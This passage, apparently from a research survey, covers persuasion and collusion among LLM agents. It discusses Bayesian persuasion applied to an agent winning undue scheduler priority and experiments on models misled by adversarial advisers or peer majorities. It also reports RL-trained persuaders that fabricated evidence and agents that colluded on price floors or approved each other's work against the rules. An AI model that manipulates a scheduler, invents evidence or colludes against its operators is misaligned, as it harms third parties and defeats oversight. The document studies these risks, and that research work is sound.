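An agent can also influence the scheduler without giving up resources to send a signal if it can commit to a reporting rule before it knows whether its job is urgent. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) explain this in *Bayesian Persuasion* with a prosecutor who wants a conviction and a judge who wants the right verdict. The judge initially thinks the defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and convicts if that probability reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses which investigation to run and must report its result honestly.

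The same numbers apply to the queue. Suppose the agent's rule says "urgent" for every urgent job and for 3/7 of the others, chosen at random. It says "not urgent" for the rest. The scheduler knows the rule and can work out how often it will read "urgent":

0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6.

Half of those reports come from jobs that really are urgent, so by Bayes' rule a job reported as "urgent" has a 0.3/0.6, or 50%, probability of being urgent, which is just enough for the scheduler to grant priority. The scheduler therefore grants 60% of requests, although it knows that only 30% of jobs are urgent and that the agent designed the reporting rule to win as many grants as possible.

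The agent can't push the rule any further. If it said "urgent" for half of the routine jobs, the probability after that report would be 0.3/0.65, or about 46%, and the scheduler would refuse every request. Nor does the agent gain by calling any urgent job "not urgent". The best rule therefore leaves the scheduler certain when it refuses and exactly undecided when it grants. (Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that an undecided receiver does what the sender wants.)

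Bayes' rule requires only that the scheduler's beliefs after the report average out to its belief beforehand. Here they are 0% in 40% of cases and 50% in the other 60%, for an average of 30%. The agent gains because the scheduler switches from refusing to granting at 50%. Lowering the scheduler's estimate from 30% to 0% doesn't hurt the agent, since the scheduler would have refused anyway, while raising it to 50% wins a grant. Kamenica and Gentzkow generalize this by plotting the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief and drawing the lowest concave curve that never falls below the plot. The height of that curve at the starting belief is the most the sender can get. In the queue, the curve rises in a straight line from 0 at a belief of 0% to 1 at a belief of 50%, so at 30% its height is 0.6.

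The table compares the possible arrangements. A decision is correct if the scheduler gives priority to an urgent job or refuses it to a routine one.

| Arrangement | Requests granted | Correct decisions | Agent's average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free claims that nobody can check | 0% | 70% | 0 |
| Costly signal of size 1 | 30% | 100% | 1.8 |
| Commitment to full honesty | 30% | 100% | 3 |
| Commitment to the 3/7 rule | 60% | 70% | 6 |

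The scheduler is right no more often under the 3/7 rule than it would be if it refused everyone. The agent gets all the benefit of the information, so a scheduler that can choose which reports to accept should insist on a more honest rule.

### Why the result depends on commitment

Now suppose the agent can change its report after it learns what kind of job it has. If the rule requires it to report "not urgent", it gets nothing for obeying and 10 points for reporting "urgent". Every agent with a routine job would therefore report "urgent", so the probability that a job reported as urgent really is urgent would fall back to 30%, and the scheduler would again refuse everyone.

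The arrangement fails if the agent gets even one extra attempt. If it can run the random draw twice and submit the result it prefers, it will report "urgent" for about 67% of routine jobs instead of 43%. The probability that a job reported as urgent is urgent then falls to about 39%. A program that reads the job's log and issues the report could therefore serve as a commitment only if the scheduler can inspect it and the agent can't rerun it or edit its inputs.

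Kamenica and Gentzkow list several settings where their assumption is reasonable. The law requires American prosecutors to disclose material evidence that favours the accused, schools set grading policies in advance, and medical researchers register trials before enrolling anyone. They also show that letting the sender hide results doesn't change the outcome if the receiver knows which test the sender ran and can verify whatever the sender discloses. A scheduler that knows an agent has a report and chooses not to show it can assume that the result was "not urgent". Selective disclosure is more dangerous when the receiver doesn't know how much evidence exists. If an agent shows three accurate log entries out of forty, a scheduler that doesn't know the total can't tell what the agent left out.

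Commitment can also be partial. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* considers a central bank whose report sometimes follows an official procedure and is otherwise whatever the country's leader wants. Suppose the agent in the queue can replace its official report with "urgent" 20% of the time. Lowering the share of routine jobs that the official rule labels "urgent" from 3/7 to 2/7 exactly offsets the tampering, and the scheduler still grants 60% of requests. But if the agent can replace the report more than 3/7 of the time, a job reported as "urgent" has less than a 50% chance of being urgent even under a completely honest official rule, so the scheduler grants nothing. As tampering increases, a scheduler might therefore see no change in the number of grants until they stop altogether.

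The 3/7 rule can also fail if the agent is wrong about what the scheduler believes. In *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025), the prosecutor does not know how likely the judge thinks guilt is. If the scheduler believes that 25% of jobs are urgent rather than 30%, the 3/7 rule raises the scheduler's estimate that a job is urgent to only about 44%, and every request fails. To succeed even at 25%, the agent could say "urgent" for one third of routine jobs. It would then win about 53% of requests if the true figure was 30%.

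### Persuasion between language models

The scheduler in these examples knows the agent's rule and calculates correctly. Little's (2023) survey of formal models of persuasion likewise covers only receivers that understand the sender's strategy and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, but language models may do neither.

Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, used Kamenica and Gentzkow's theory to design a test of persuasion between models. One model, the sender, argued for each of 475 controversial claims taken from collections of human debates. The receiver, Llama 3.1 8B, read either one message or three, asking a question before each. It rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7 before and after the exchange. The table shows how far its average rating moved towards the sender's side.

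| Sender | After one message | After three messages |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.23 | 1.27 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 | 1.04 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.62 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.02 | 0.23 |

Cheng and You conclude that persuasiveness grows with model size, but the two Llama models did almost equally well despite a ninefold difference in size. All the senders date from 2025 or earlier, so current models would probably score higher.

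The receiver mattered at least as much as the sender. A single message from DeepSeek-R1 moved Mistral 7B's rating by 1.48 points, more than six times as far as it moved Llama's. Even a message from an untrained model with 3 billion parameters moved Mistral's rating by 1.21 points, so Mistral may raise its rating after reading almost any argument. A control with an irrelevant message would show how much of the shift is persuasion.

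Cheng and You also trained the 3-billion-parameter model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when the receiver moved towards its side. Its gain over three messages rose from 0.21 to 0.38 points against Llama, the receiver used in training. Against Mistral, which was not used in training, the gain rose from 1.34 to as much as 1.67. Against a third receiver, Qwen, it rose only from 0.80 to 0.87 at most. The improvement therefore carried over to other receivers, though the effects were modest.

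Forty-five people read 149 of the conversations to check whether the receivers behaved sensibly. They judged that Llama had changed its opinion in a reasonable direction in 77% of cases after the first message and 85% after the third. But a change can look reasonable in one conversation and still be part of a systematic error. A Bayesian receiver can't predict that its beliefs will rise or fall on average. If Llama knew that every sender would argue in favour, it should have allowed for that, and its belief should have risen about as much as it fell across hundreds of claims. The average rise of more than a point suggests that Llama did not discount one-sided arguments enough, although a rating of support is only a rough measure of belief.

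The experiment also differs more from Kamenica and Gentzkow's model than its name suggests. The prompt tells the sender that it knows the truth or has informative signals about it, but then gives it only a claim to defend. The sender does not commit to a reporting rule or choose what to reveal from a fixed set of evidence. In one published conversation, DeepSeek-R1 supported its case with a university study, a landlord statistic and the results of a German school programme, none of which was in the prompt. The scoring did not depend on whether such evidence was real. The test therefore measures how well models argue, and the rewards could encourage them to invent evidence as easily as to disclose it selectively.

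A closer test would give the sender a fixed set of facts, including some that hurt its case, and let the receiver read the sender's reporting rule before acting. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, the trading study in which agents sometimes withheld what they knew, shows that researchers can at least control which facts they give agents.

### Steering a group through what its members see

A manager can change what agents do without sending them arguments, by deciding which agents can see one another's past actions. Ilami and Heydari (2026) tested this in *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* with groups of ten copies of Qwen 2.5 7B. Each group played one of six games for 20 rounds, and the agents could not send messages. By default, an agent saw only its own history and an anonymous summary of the last round, such as how many agents had gone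 to the bar in one game. An agent with a link to another could also see that agent's past actions, but not its payoffs.

The researchers gave the manager a budget of 0, 10, 25, 40, 55, 70 or 90 links, where 90 let everyone see everyone. They ran 1,080 games, 12 for each condition. A program, not an agent, filled the manager's role. It placed the links at random after the first round or used one of four fixed layouts, so the experiment shows what a manager could achieve but not whether a model would make good choices in that role.

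The table gives the group's total score, with later rounds counting slightly less than earlier ones.

| Game | The choice each agent makes | No links | All 90 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | Try an unknown option or take a safe reward | 1,823 | 2,031 |
| Sum guessing | Pick a number so that the group hits a hidden total | −8,640 | −5,665 |
| Stag Hunt | Hunt the stag, which needs all ten, or a hare | 2,082 | 2,408 |
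| Public goods | Pay into a shared pool or keep the tokens | 9,299 | 5,514 |
| Threshold public goods | Pay towards a project that rewards everyone once funded | 3,628 | 2,793 |
| El Farol | Go to a bar that is worth visiting only if uncrowded | 192 | 125 |

More links helped in the bandit and guessing games and made no clear difference in the Stag Hunt. They did harm in the other three games, where an agent can gain at the group's expense. The harm was greatest in absolute terms in the public goods game, where each token an agent contributes returns half a token to that agent and five to the group as a whole. Judging from the scores, agents contributed about 13 of their 20 tokens on average when they had no links, but only about 6 when everyone could see everyone.

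Ilami and Heydari explain this by imitation. They compared each agent's next move with the earlier moves of agents it could see and agents it couldn't. In five games, agents' moves shifted towards those of the agents they could see, but in El Farol, where it pays to do what others don't, they shifted away. In the public goods game, low contributions spread. High contributions could have spread in the same way, so the result depends on how this model behaves as well as on the rules of the game.

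A larger budget didn't always do more harm. In the threshold game, the score fell to 3,057 with 40 links, recovered to 3,572 with 70 and then dropped to its lowest point with 90. The researchers suggest that links spread free-riding but also helped the group coordinate to reach the threshold.

The researchers then kept the budget at 40 links and compared four layouts. One, the barbell, split the agents into two tight clusters joined by a narrow bridge. Another, the hub layout, gave a few agents many more links than the rest. In all three games where links did harm, the barbell scored worst, 13% to 33% below the hub layout, which scored best. The researchers think free-riding became entrenched within each cluster, but the four layouts differ in too many ways at once to confirm this. Layout made no significant difference in the guessing game or the Stag Hunt. The researchers also varied when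 agents saw the information, and found no significant difference between early and late disclosure after correcting for the number of comparisons.

Choosing links did not help a group that was already playing badly. In El Farol, the best possible result is 64 points a round, with six agents at the bar. Groups without links averaged about 15, and groups with all 90 links averaged about 10, the same as if nobody had ever gone to the bar. The prompt may have contributed, since it told agents that going to the bar was usually the better choice. The researchers had also used pilot runs to tune the games so that information could affect the results, so the effects may be larger than they would be elsewhere. Results from one small model and six games do not establish a general law, but they are a reason to test the effects of visibility before increasing it.

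In the priority queue, for example, a scheduler might publish every agent's past requests to discourage exaggeration. But if most of those requests are exaggerated and agents copy what they see, publishing them could spread exaggeration instead.

### When steering becomes manipulation

Deciding who sees what is often ordinary management. In the public goods game, an operator that hides individual contributions still shows every agent an accurate total, and the group earns more as a result without anyone having to believe anything false. If the operator instead showed each agent only the two most generous contributors and let it assume they were typical, contributions might rise further, but only because the agents had drawn a false conclusion that the operator intended. This would be manipulation, even though every number shown is true and the group may benefit.

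Small choices of wording can also mislead. In Ilami and Heydari's experiment, an agent with no links read "No additional information is available", even if other agents in its group had links. This was true for that agent, but it could easily take the sentence to mean that no other agent knew more than it did.

The 3/7 rule is harder to classify. The scheduler knows the rule, believes nothing false and makes the best decision available to it, so the agent has not deceived it. But half of the jobs that receive priority are routine, and they delay other agents that never agreed to the rule. If the scheduler can refuse the rule and demand a better one, the arrangement resembles hard bargaining. If the agent controls the only source of information and the scheduler must accept the rule, the agent is exploiting that control at other agents' expense. Authority over the information also matters.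 An operator is normally entitled to decide what its own agents can read, but an agent is not entitled to hide entries in a shared log to win priority.

One practical check is to tell receivers how the information they see was chosen, then run the task again to see whether it still influences them. Committed reporting passes by design, because it already assumes that the receiver knows the reporting rule. Showing only the generous contributors would probably fail, at least with agents that can work out what the selection implies. The check can give false alarms if the wording of the disclosure makes agents suspicious, as it may have done in El Mir and colleagues' Stag Hunt.

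## How agents weigh what their peers tell them

An agent that shares a deployment with others often receives several reports on the same question, and they often agree. A claim made by four agents should convince it more than a claim made by one only if the four could have been wrong independently of each other.

### What agreement is worth

Suppose a scheduler has no idea whether a job is urgent, and asks four agents that are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, all four will say "urgent" about an urgent job with probability 0.7⁴, or 0.2401, and about a routine job with probability 0.3⁴, or 0.0081. By Bayes' rule, four votes for "urgent" make the probability that the job is urgent

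0.2401/(0.2401 + 0.0081) = 97%.

Now suppose the four are copies of one model that read the same log, so that when one makes a mistake they all do. The second, third and fourth votes add nothing to the first, and the scheduler should be only 70% confident.

Most groups of copies probably fall between these extremes. In the table's model, the four give one shared answer with some fixed probability and otherwise answer independently.

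| Chance that the four answer as one | Justified confidence when all four agree |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
| 10% | 88% |
| 25% | 81% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 100% | 70% |

Even a small chance of shared reasoning matters, because independent agents are rarely all wrong together. The probability that all four are wrong is 0.8% if they are independent, and 3.7% if there is a 10% chance that they share the same reasoning and so give the same answer. Dissent from outside the group also counts for more than it seems. If four perfect copies say "urgent" and one agent with independent errors and the same accuracy says "routine", the scheduler should return to a 50% probability of "urgent".

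Copies of a model share mistakes. When Anthropic asked a swarm of agents to work together and each create something impressive, more than half built either ray tracers (programs that draw images by simulating light) or compilers that could compile themselves. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could have warned one another.

A second copy can still be useful if it has read something different. If one copy reads the job's log and another reads the owner's list of deadlines, the scheduler has two sources, though the copies may misread them in the same way. A careful receiver counts sources of evidence instead of agents, and a receiver that is also a copy shouldn't treat its own agreement as an independent check.

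### A lying scout and a hidden fact

Anthropic published two experiments in August 2026 that test opposite mistakes. In the first, a listener agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't observe. Four scripted scouts reported to it. Each covered part of that world, such as the speed of a certain route, and the parts overlapped somewhat. One scout lied at a fixed rate about facts that affected the decisions. Nobody told the listener that a source might be unreliable, but a false report would eventually contradict an honest one.

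As the scout lied more often, Claude Mythos 5 kept choosing correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Newer models generally came closer to the score of a listener that knew which scout was lying. The scores measure the listener's decisions, not just what it said about the scouts. However, the lying scout was scripted and didn't adapt. A strategic liar could report accurately until a large decision came up, as in Sobel's theory of credibility, leaving the listener few contradictions to find.

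The second experiment used groups of four agents that chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all members shared favoured the worse option, but facts held by individual members should have led the group to choose the better one. The agents discussed the choice and then voted. Groups of Mythos 5 agents gave the better option a majority in about 85% of episodes, while groups of other models did so in only 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. If a 2–2 tie counts as a failure, four agents voting by coin flip would succeed in 31% of episodes, so some groups of the other models did no better than chance and some did worse.

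The votes alone don't show where the discussions failed. An agent may not have realised that its private fact was decisive, or it may have mentioned the fact but failed to move the others from the apparent consensus. Anthropic notes that both happen in human groups.

More suspicion would help in the first experiment but do harm in the second. A receiver that ignores any agent that disagrees with two others is protected from the lying scout, and Anthropic used a similar rule as one of its benchmarks. But in the second experiment the agent with the decisive fact disagrees with everyone, so the receiver would ignore it too. If the receiver relaxes the rule to consider that agent's claims, it also has to consider the liar's.

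A receiver can avoid this trade-off by separating facts from conclusions. The lying scout contradicts other scouts about something they can all see, whereas the group member with the hidden fact reports something the others never saw and disagrees with them only about what to choose. A receiver that keeps track of what each source could have observed has reason to discount the scout and listen to the group member. Mythos 5 had the best results in both experiments, so a model can evidently be good at both. However, a liar can invent a fact that only it could know, and then the receiver needs an audit, a costly signal or a record of past reports.

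### Recognising bad advice and taking it anyway

The listener in the scout experiment had to use contradictions to work out who was lying. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a simpler problem, in which they could judge directly whether the advice was good or bad. The agents had to navigate dangerous websites, avoid scams while shopping online, and decide which changes to accept into an unsafe code repository. An adviser either helped them or tried to make them fail. The table shows how often each model succeeded, averaged over the three tasks.

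| Model | No adviser | Malicious adviser | Helpful adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 67% | 30% | 83% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 69% | 23% | 88% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 73% | 25% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 74% | 47% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 28% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72% | 30% | 75% |

The models are recent, and the scores reflect what they did in the test environments. Robinson and colleagues conclude that skill at a task is separate from *vigilance*, the ability to tell which messages to rely on. The averages are weak evidence for this, because all six models did about equally well alone. Individual tasks support it better. DeepSeek navigated the websites perfectly without advice but succeeded only 25% of the time with a malicious adviser. Opus dropped from 75% to zero on the same task, but lost only 10 percentage points on the code repository. A model could also ignore good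 advice and still be misled by bad advice. In the shopping task, Opus scored 70% with no adviser, 60% with a helpful one and 30% with a malicious one.

The study also used ten puzzles from Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Bad advice lowered success by 20 percentage points on average, and good advice raised it by 18. Bad advice hurt every model except Qwen and Opus, so a model's vigilance on a puzzle may not carry over to a shopping site.

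The agents could usually recognise the bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the recommended action from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), the average rating was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for helpful advice. The agents seem to have failed because they didn't assess the advice unless asked, much as Anthropic's models understood that sources have incentives but didn't act on it. Robinson and colleagues suspect the cause is training models to satisfy users, but they didn't test this.

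They then built a procedure that forces the assessment. One query extracts the recommended action from the advice. A second rates that action without seeing the advice, giving a value *v*. A third chooses an action as if there were no adviser. The program also keeps a trust score λ for the adviser, which starts at 0.5. After each rating, Bayes' rule gives

*q* = (1 + *v*)λ / [(1 + *v*)λ + (1 − *v*)(1 − λ)],

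and λ moves part of the way towards *q*, by 0.5 × |*v*| × (*q* − λ). The agent takes the adviser's action over its own only if λ exceeds τ, an estimate of how often the agent succeeds alone.

This raised success from 31% to 67% with a malicious adviser but lowered it from 91% to 74% with a helpful one. Success fell with the helpful adviser because the agent ignored its early recommendations. If τ is 0.7 and each recommendation earns a rating of +0.5, λ rises to 0.56, 0.62, 0.67 and then 0.72, so the agent ignores three good recommendations before it follows one. A simpler remedy, a sentence warning that the advice might be manipulative, raised success by 18 percentage points with malicious advisers and lowered it by 16 with helpful ones.

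An agent that ignored every adviser would have succeeded 71% of the time, about as often as one using the procedure. On these averages, trusting everyone works best if fewer than about a third of advisers are malicious, ignoring everyone works best if more than about 39% are, and the procedure works best only in between. This comparison counts every failure equally, although falling for a scam may do far more harm than missing a good offer. It also leaves out tasks that an agent can't do without outside information.

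Training might avoid some of this loss. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) used automatically generated dialogues to train models both to reject misinformation and to accept corrections. The work covers answers to trivia questions, so it doesn't show whether such training would change what agents do.

### Majorities, long arguments and rhetoric

When an agent has several advisers instead of one, it can consider how many give the same answer as well as the quality of their advice. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave one agent the answers and reasoning of five peers and asked it for a final decision. They secretly told between zero and five of the peers to argue for a wrong answer. The questions covered academic subjects, social stereotypes and the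 choice of software tools.

Most models stayed accurate against one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed once there were three. With five, Gemma 3 12B answered correctly less than 10% of the time. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a smaller model, fell steadily from the first adversary onwards.

Ko and colleagues compare this with Solomon Asch's experiments, in which people went along with a group's obviously wrong answer. But siding with a majority can be sensible. If five peers are independent and each is right 70% of the time on a question with two options, a 3–2 majority is right 70% of the time. The agent wrongly treated these peers as independent, when they all ran on the same model as the agent and the adversaries' errors came from a common instruction. The agent could not have known about the instruction, but it could have checked its peers' reasoning.

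The researchers tested three further influences, mostly on Qwen2.5 7B and 14B:

- **Expertise.** Larger models made more effective adversaries. In several tasks, Qwen2.5 14B misled other Qwen models more than GPT-4o did, which suggests that a familiar style of argument may help. Nobody told the agent which models its peers were, so it could infer expertise only from what they wrote.
- **Length.** A single adversary did more damage with three paragraphs than with one sentence. The difference was 3 to 4 percentage points for the 7B model on the stereotype questions, and about 10 for the 14B model where the question supplied enough information to answer it. Longer arguments may also have contained more reasons, so the effect isn't necessarily one of length alone.
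- **Rhetoric.** Appeals to credibility, logic or emotion did not make adversaries more effective against the 7B model. Against the 14B model, appeals to credibility and logic worked on academic questions, and all three worked on stereotype questions that lacked the information needed to answer them, lowering accuracy by up to 7 points.

All these results concern agents' answers rather than their actions. Even in the tool test, the agent only had to name a tool. The results also come from small or old models, the others being GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Ko and colleagues report similar susceptibility in a reasoning model, but Robinson's results are better evidence about current agents.

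### When the peer is a different model

Ko's finding that larger models persuade better doesn't hold everywhere. Laustsen and colleagues ran the two-agent classification tests described at the start on seven open models. Larger models seemed more persuasive overall, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers left out pairs in which both agents ran on the same model. Ko's adversaries may have needed more skill, because they had to defend answers they had been told were wrong, while the peers in Laustsen's tests argued for answers they had actually given.

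Influence depended more on the receiver than on the sender, with average influence varying about twice as much across receivers as across senders (standard deviations of 0.19 and 0.10). Gemma 27B was the easiest to persuade, with an average influence score of 0.78 to 0.89 depending on the task. GPT-OSS 20B was persuasive but hard to persuade, scoring only 0.28 as a receiver when it judged whether texts were sarcastic.

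Gemma 27B labelled 99.95% of the sarcasm texts the same way in all ten repetitions, but it usually changed its answer after reading one peer's response. Laustsen and colleagues call this consistency "certainty", but it may reflect a default answer. Gemma labelled about 92% of the texts as sarcastic every time, although only about half were. An operator who gets the same answer from an agent ten times has learned little about whether a peer could change it.

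In some pairings, disagreement made the receiver more committed to its first answer. This happened in 15% of sarcasm cases, 12% of commonsense questions and 7% of sentiment judgements. The effect was strongest in Qwen 72B, which looked resistant to influence partly because it often moved away from its peer's position.

Qwen's resistance also depended on what was in its prompt. When the researchers removed its own earlier answer, Llama 70B's influence over it rose from 0.13 to 0.76. Removing both agents' explanations instead raised it to 0.53. When Llama was the receiver, removing its earlier answer made little difference, and removing the explanations made it slightly harder to persuade. Agents built on some models may therefore be much easier to persuade when they can no longer read their earlier answers or reasoning.

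Another test swapped the two agents' answers and explanations, so that each read its own reasoning as if a peer had written it. Llama 70B became harder to persuade, while GPT-OSS 20B became easier to persuade. Both gave more weight to GPT-OSS's explanations regardless of which agent appeared to have written them, which suggests they responded more to the content than to the apparent author.

Mixing models made GPT-OSS 17% to 79% less susceptible to peer influence and Llama 70B 13% to 27% more susceptible. These comparisons are uneven because two copies of a model could disagree only on texts that the model labelled inconsistently. Mixed pairs were also more accurate than pairs of copies, as expected if copies share errors. Peer influence improved accuracy mainly on the hardest task, sarcasm, and generally reduced it on sentiment, the easiest.

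The study measured labels, not actions, and used compressed versions of models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), which considers models as legal decision-makers, cites earlier work that found larger models and reasoning models harder to persuade. Larger models may therefore resist persuasion better on some tasks, but an operator can't rely on size.

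Being persuasive and being hard to persuade seem to be largely separate abilities. *AREG*, a benchmark in which models try to persuade one another to give up resources, found only a weak correlation between the two (0.33) and no clear link between performance and scale. Models that asked questions to verify a request resisted better than models that simply refused. *Persuade Me if You Can* (Bozdag, Mehri and colleagues) also treats susceptibility to persuasion as a separate property that existing safety evaluations don't capture.

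### Persuaders that learn to invent evidence

A receiver that responds mainly to an argument's content is vulnerable to a sender that fabricates it. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, by rewarding them only for how far they moved a receiver's stated belief. Against a receiver playing a stubborn character, training raised the average shift from 0.49 to 0.86 for the 4B model and from 0.37 to 0.86 for the 8B model.

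The models achieved this partly by lying more. In test cases based on the Old Bailey, London's criminal court, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. The models also became more coercive, using phrases such as "I urge you to update your belief". Models trained against the stubborn receiver used false information in nearly every game, compared with 73% of games for those trained against a neutral one.

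This confirms the worry that scoring like Cheng and You's could reward invented evidence. It also suggests that vigilance can backfire, because a receiver that is hard to persuade but doesn't check facts may teach senders to fabricate more. The results concern stated beliefs and small models, but a larger model would have the same incentive.

### When opinions and actions come apart

An agent can change what it says without changing what it does, or the reverse. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026) placed persuaders in agent networks based on real social networks, using four underlying models and 55 policy statements. The researchers read the agents' posts and also questioned the agents separately about their views. Agents rarely announced the changes of view that this questioning detected, and the actions they chose sometimes didn't match what they wrote. Persuaders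 also carried out only part of the strategies they had planned.

In networks with competing persuaders, an agent that had directly read what a persuader wrote was more likely to change its view in the next round. Agents not assigned to persuade also passed on some influence, though less. An operator who reads only the public posts could therefore miss both the change and how it spread.

Persuasion might also affect later work on a different subject. In *Persuasion Propagation*, Jeong, Houmansadr and colleagues (2026) gave an agent arguments on a controversial topic such as climate engineering, then had it write code or research an unrelated question on the web. One comparison group had a conversation of the same length and structure without persuasion, and another had no extra conversation. The main tests measured behaviour directly and used GPT-4.1 nano, a small and dated model.

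| Average behaviour | No extra conversation | Neutral conversation | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web research, seconds | 83 | 61 | 96 |
| Web research, sites visited | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.4 |
| Coding, seconds | 21 | 51 | 25 |
| Coding, average size of a revision | 8.3 | 5.0 | 7.9 |

Compared with the neutral group, agents that had read persuasive text spent 56% more time on web research and visited 16% more sites. They also finished coding faster and made larger revisions. But on all these measures, they were closer to agents that had no extra conversation. Jeong and colleagues acknowledge this pattern but still attribute the changes to persuasion. The neutral conversation may instead have disrupted the agents' normal behaviour more than persuasion did.

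Agents that were persuaded to change their stated view behaved broadly like those that were not, and the researchers found no reliable link between how easily an agent changed its view and how much its later work changed. Stated views were unstable even without any persuasive tactic. In a separate test that used none, GPT-4.1 nano adopted a lasting new stance in 52% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87%.

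In another test, agents told directly to believe a claim before a web task ran an average of 3.2 searches, compared with 4.4 for those told to disbelieve it and 4.3 for those given neutral text. The earlier text affected later actions, but being told to believe the claim reduced searching, whereas persuasion had increased it. Irrelevant text does seem to alter how an agent works, but the evidence that persuasion itself does is much weaker.

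### Groups that converge without instruction

Agents can also end up alike without anyone trying to persuade them. In Anthropic's fiction workshop, where agents wrote stories and criticised one another's work, several agents in several runs called their first submission "The Cartographer's Last Commission", although nobody had suggested a subject. Because these were first submissions, the similarity probably came from the model rather than from influence between agents. To show that influence made agents converge, researchers need to compare their choices with what the same agents choose alone.

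Laustsen and colleagues cite research, including *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025), in which interaction created group biases that tests of isolated models did not detect. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose 60% of a large population favours option A when asked alone. In each round, every agent reads the choices of five randomly selected others and adopts the majority's choice. The probability that at least three of the five favour A is 68%, so about 68% of the population favours A after the first round. The share rises to 81%, 95% and 99.9% over the next three rounds. If A had started at 40%, its share would have fallen to 0.1% in the same four rounds.

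No agent in this population has a strong preference or an instruction to agree, but the outcome can still be predicted from individual responses if someone has measured how an agent responds to peers as well as what it chooses alone. If each agent adopted A with a probability equal to the share of its peers favouring A, instead of following the majority, the population would on average stay at 60%. Ko's results suggest that many models are closer to the majority rule, since their accuracy held up against two adversaries and collapsed with three.

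Real populations will be harder to predict. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* found that the spread of opinions depended on the combination of network, topic, competition between persuaders and the model's initial leanings. In a mixed population, each model may also respond differently to each of the others, as Laustsen's pairs did, so an operator would need to test the mixture it intends to run.

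## Collusion, conflict and truces over shared resources

Suppose an agent that shares a job queue posts, "Let's each check the queue only once a minute," and an agent that sells drinks in a market posts, "Let's none of us charge less than 15." Both messages are cheap talk, and they ask every agent to hold back so that all of them do better. The first leaves more capacity for everyone, but the second makes buyers pay more. Whether an agreement among agents is cooperation or collusion depends on whom it harms, which the wording may not reveal.

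*Collusion* here means coordination that benefits the agents at a third party's expense or against their operators' rules. The Polish newspaper report *Im dłużej i częściej agenty AI ze sobą kooperują*, in Rzeczpospolita, describes a September 2026 study in which Stanford and Georgia Tech researchers found that paired agents came to approve each other's work against the rules.

Huang and colleagues define tacit collusion by two conditions. The agents must together earn more than they could in any competitive equilibrium of a single round, and no agent may gain by deviating alone, because the others would respond later. Neither condition covers effects on anyone outside the group. Two agents would meet both conditions if they reported their true needs to an allocator and each was ready to resume inflating its requests if the other did, even though the allocator benefits from their honesty.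 An overseer therefore can't recognise collusion from the agents' strategies and earnings alone, and has to check who else is affected.

### How a price floor holds

Suppose three sellers buy the same drink for 10. In each round, 30 buyers each want one drink and will pay up to 20. They all go to the cheapest seller, or split evenly if prices are equal. Competition pushes the price down to about 10, because a seller that charges more than its rivals sells nothing.

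If the sellers agree on a floor of 15, each sells 10 drinks at a profit of 5 and earns 50 a round. A seller that charges 14.99 instead gets all 30 buyers and earns about 150. Suppose the others then charge 10 in every later round, so that nobody makes a profit again. If a seller gives each round δ times the weight of the round before, keeping to the floor is worth

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50/(1 − δ).

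This is at least 150 if δ is 2/3 or more. A seller that otherwise cares equally about all rounds would undercut if it expected only a 50% chance of another round, but would keep to the floor if it expected a 90% chance.

| Agreed floor | Each seller's profit per round | Profit from undercutting once | Weight on the future needed | Extra cost to buyers per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20 | about 60 | 2/3 | 60 |
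| 15 | 50 | about 150 | 2/3 | 150 |
| 20 | 100 | about 300 | 2/3 | 300 |

The required weight is the same at every floor, because a higher price raises the profits from keeping and breaking the agreement in the same proportion. Talking can help the sellers settle on 15 rather than 12 or 20, but it doesn't change their incentives. A seller can still triple its profit for one round by undercutting the agreed price.

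The number of sellers changes the incentives. With *n* sellers, undercutting multiplies a seller's profit by about *n*, so the floor holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/*n*. This minimum is 3/4 for four sellers and 7/8 for eight.

### Sellers that can talk privately

Anthropic ran a similar market with three to eight agents. They had the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on price floors. In the first round, one agent wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate which niches each seller would cover. Dividing the market this way could make a floor easier to keep, since sellers with separate customers have less to gain by undercutting each other.

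Anthropic doesn't report how long the floors lasted, how high they were or whether larger groups broke them more often. The experiment therefore shows that agents readily agree on a floor, but provides less evidence about whether they keep to it.

Huang and colleagues found collusion less consistently. In their game, three sellers with a cost of 10 posted prices for ten rounds and could broadcast non-binding messages. The prompts did not mention collusion. The researchers counted a run as collusive if prices rose over time or the winning price stayed at 15 or above. This happened in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised sellers to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, reward-seeking personality.

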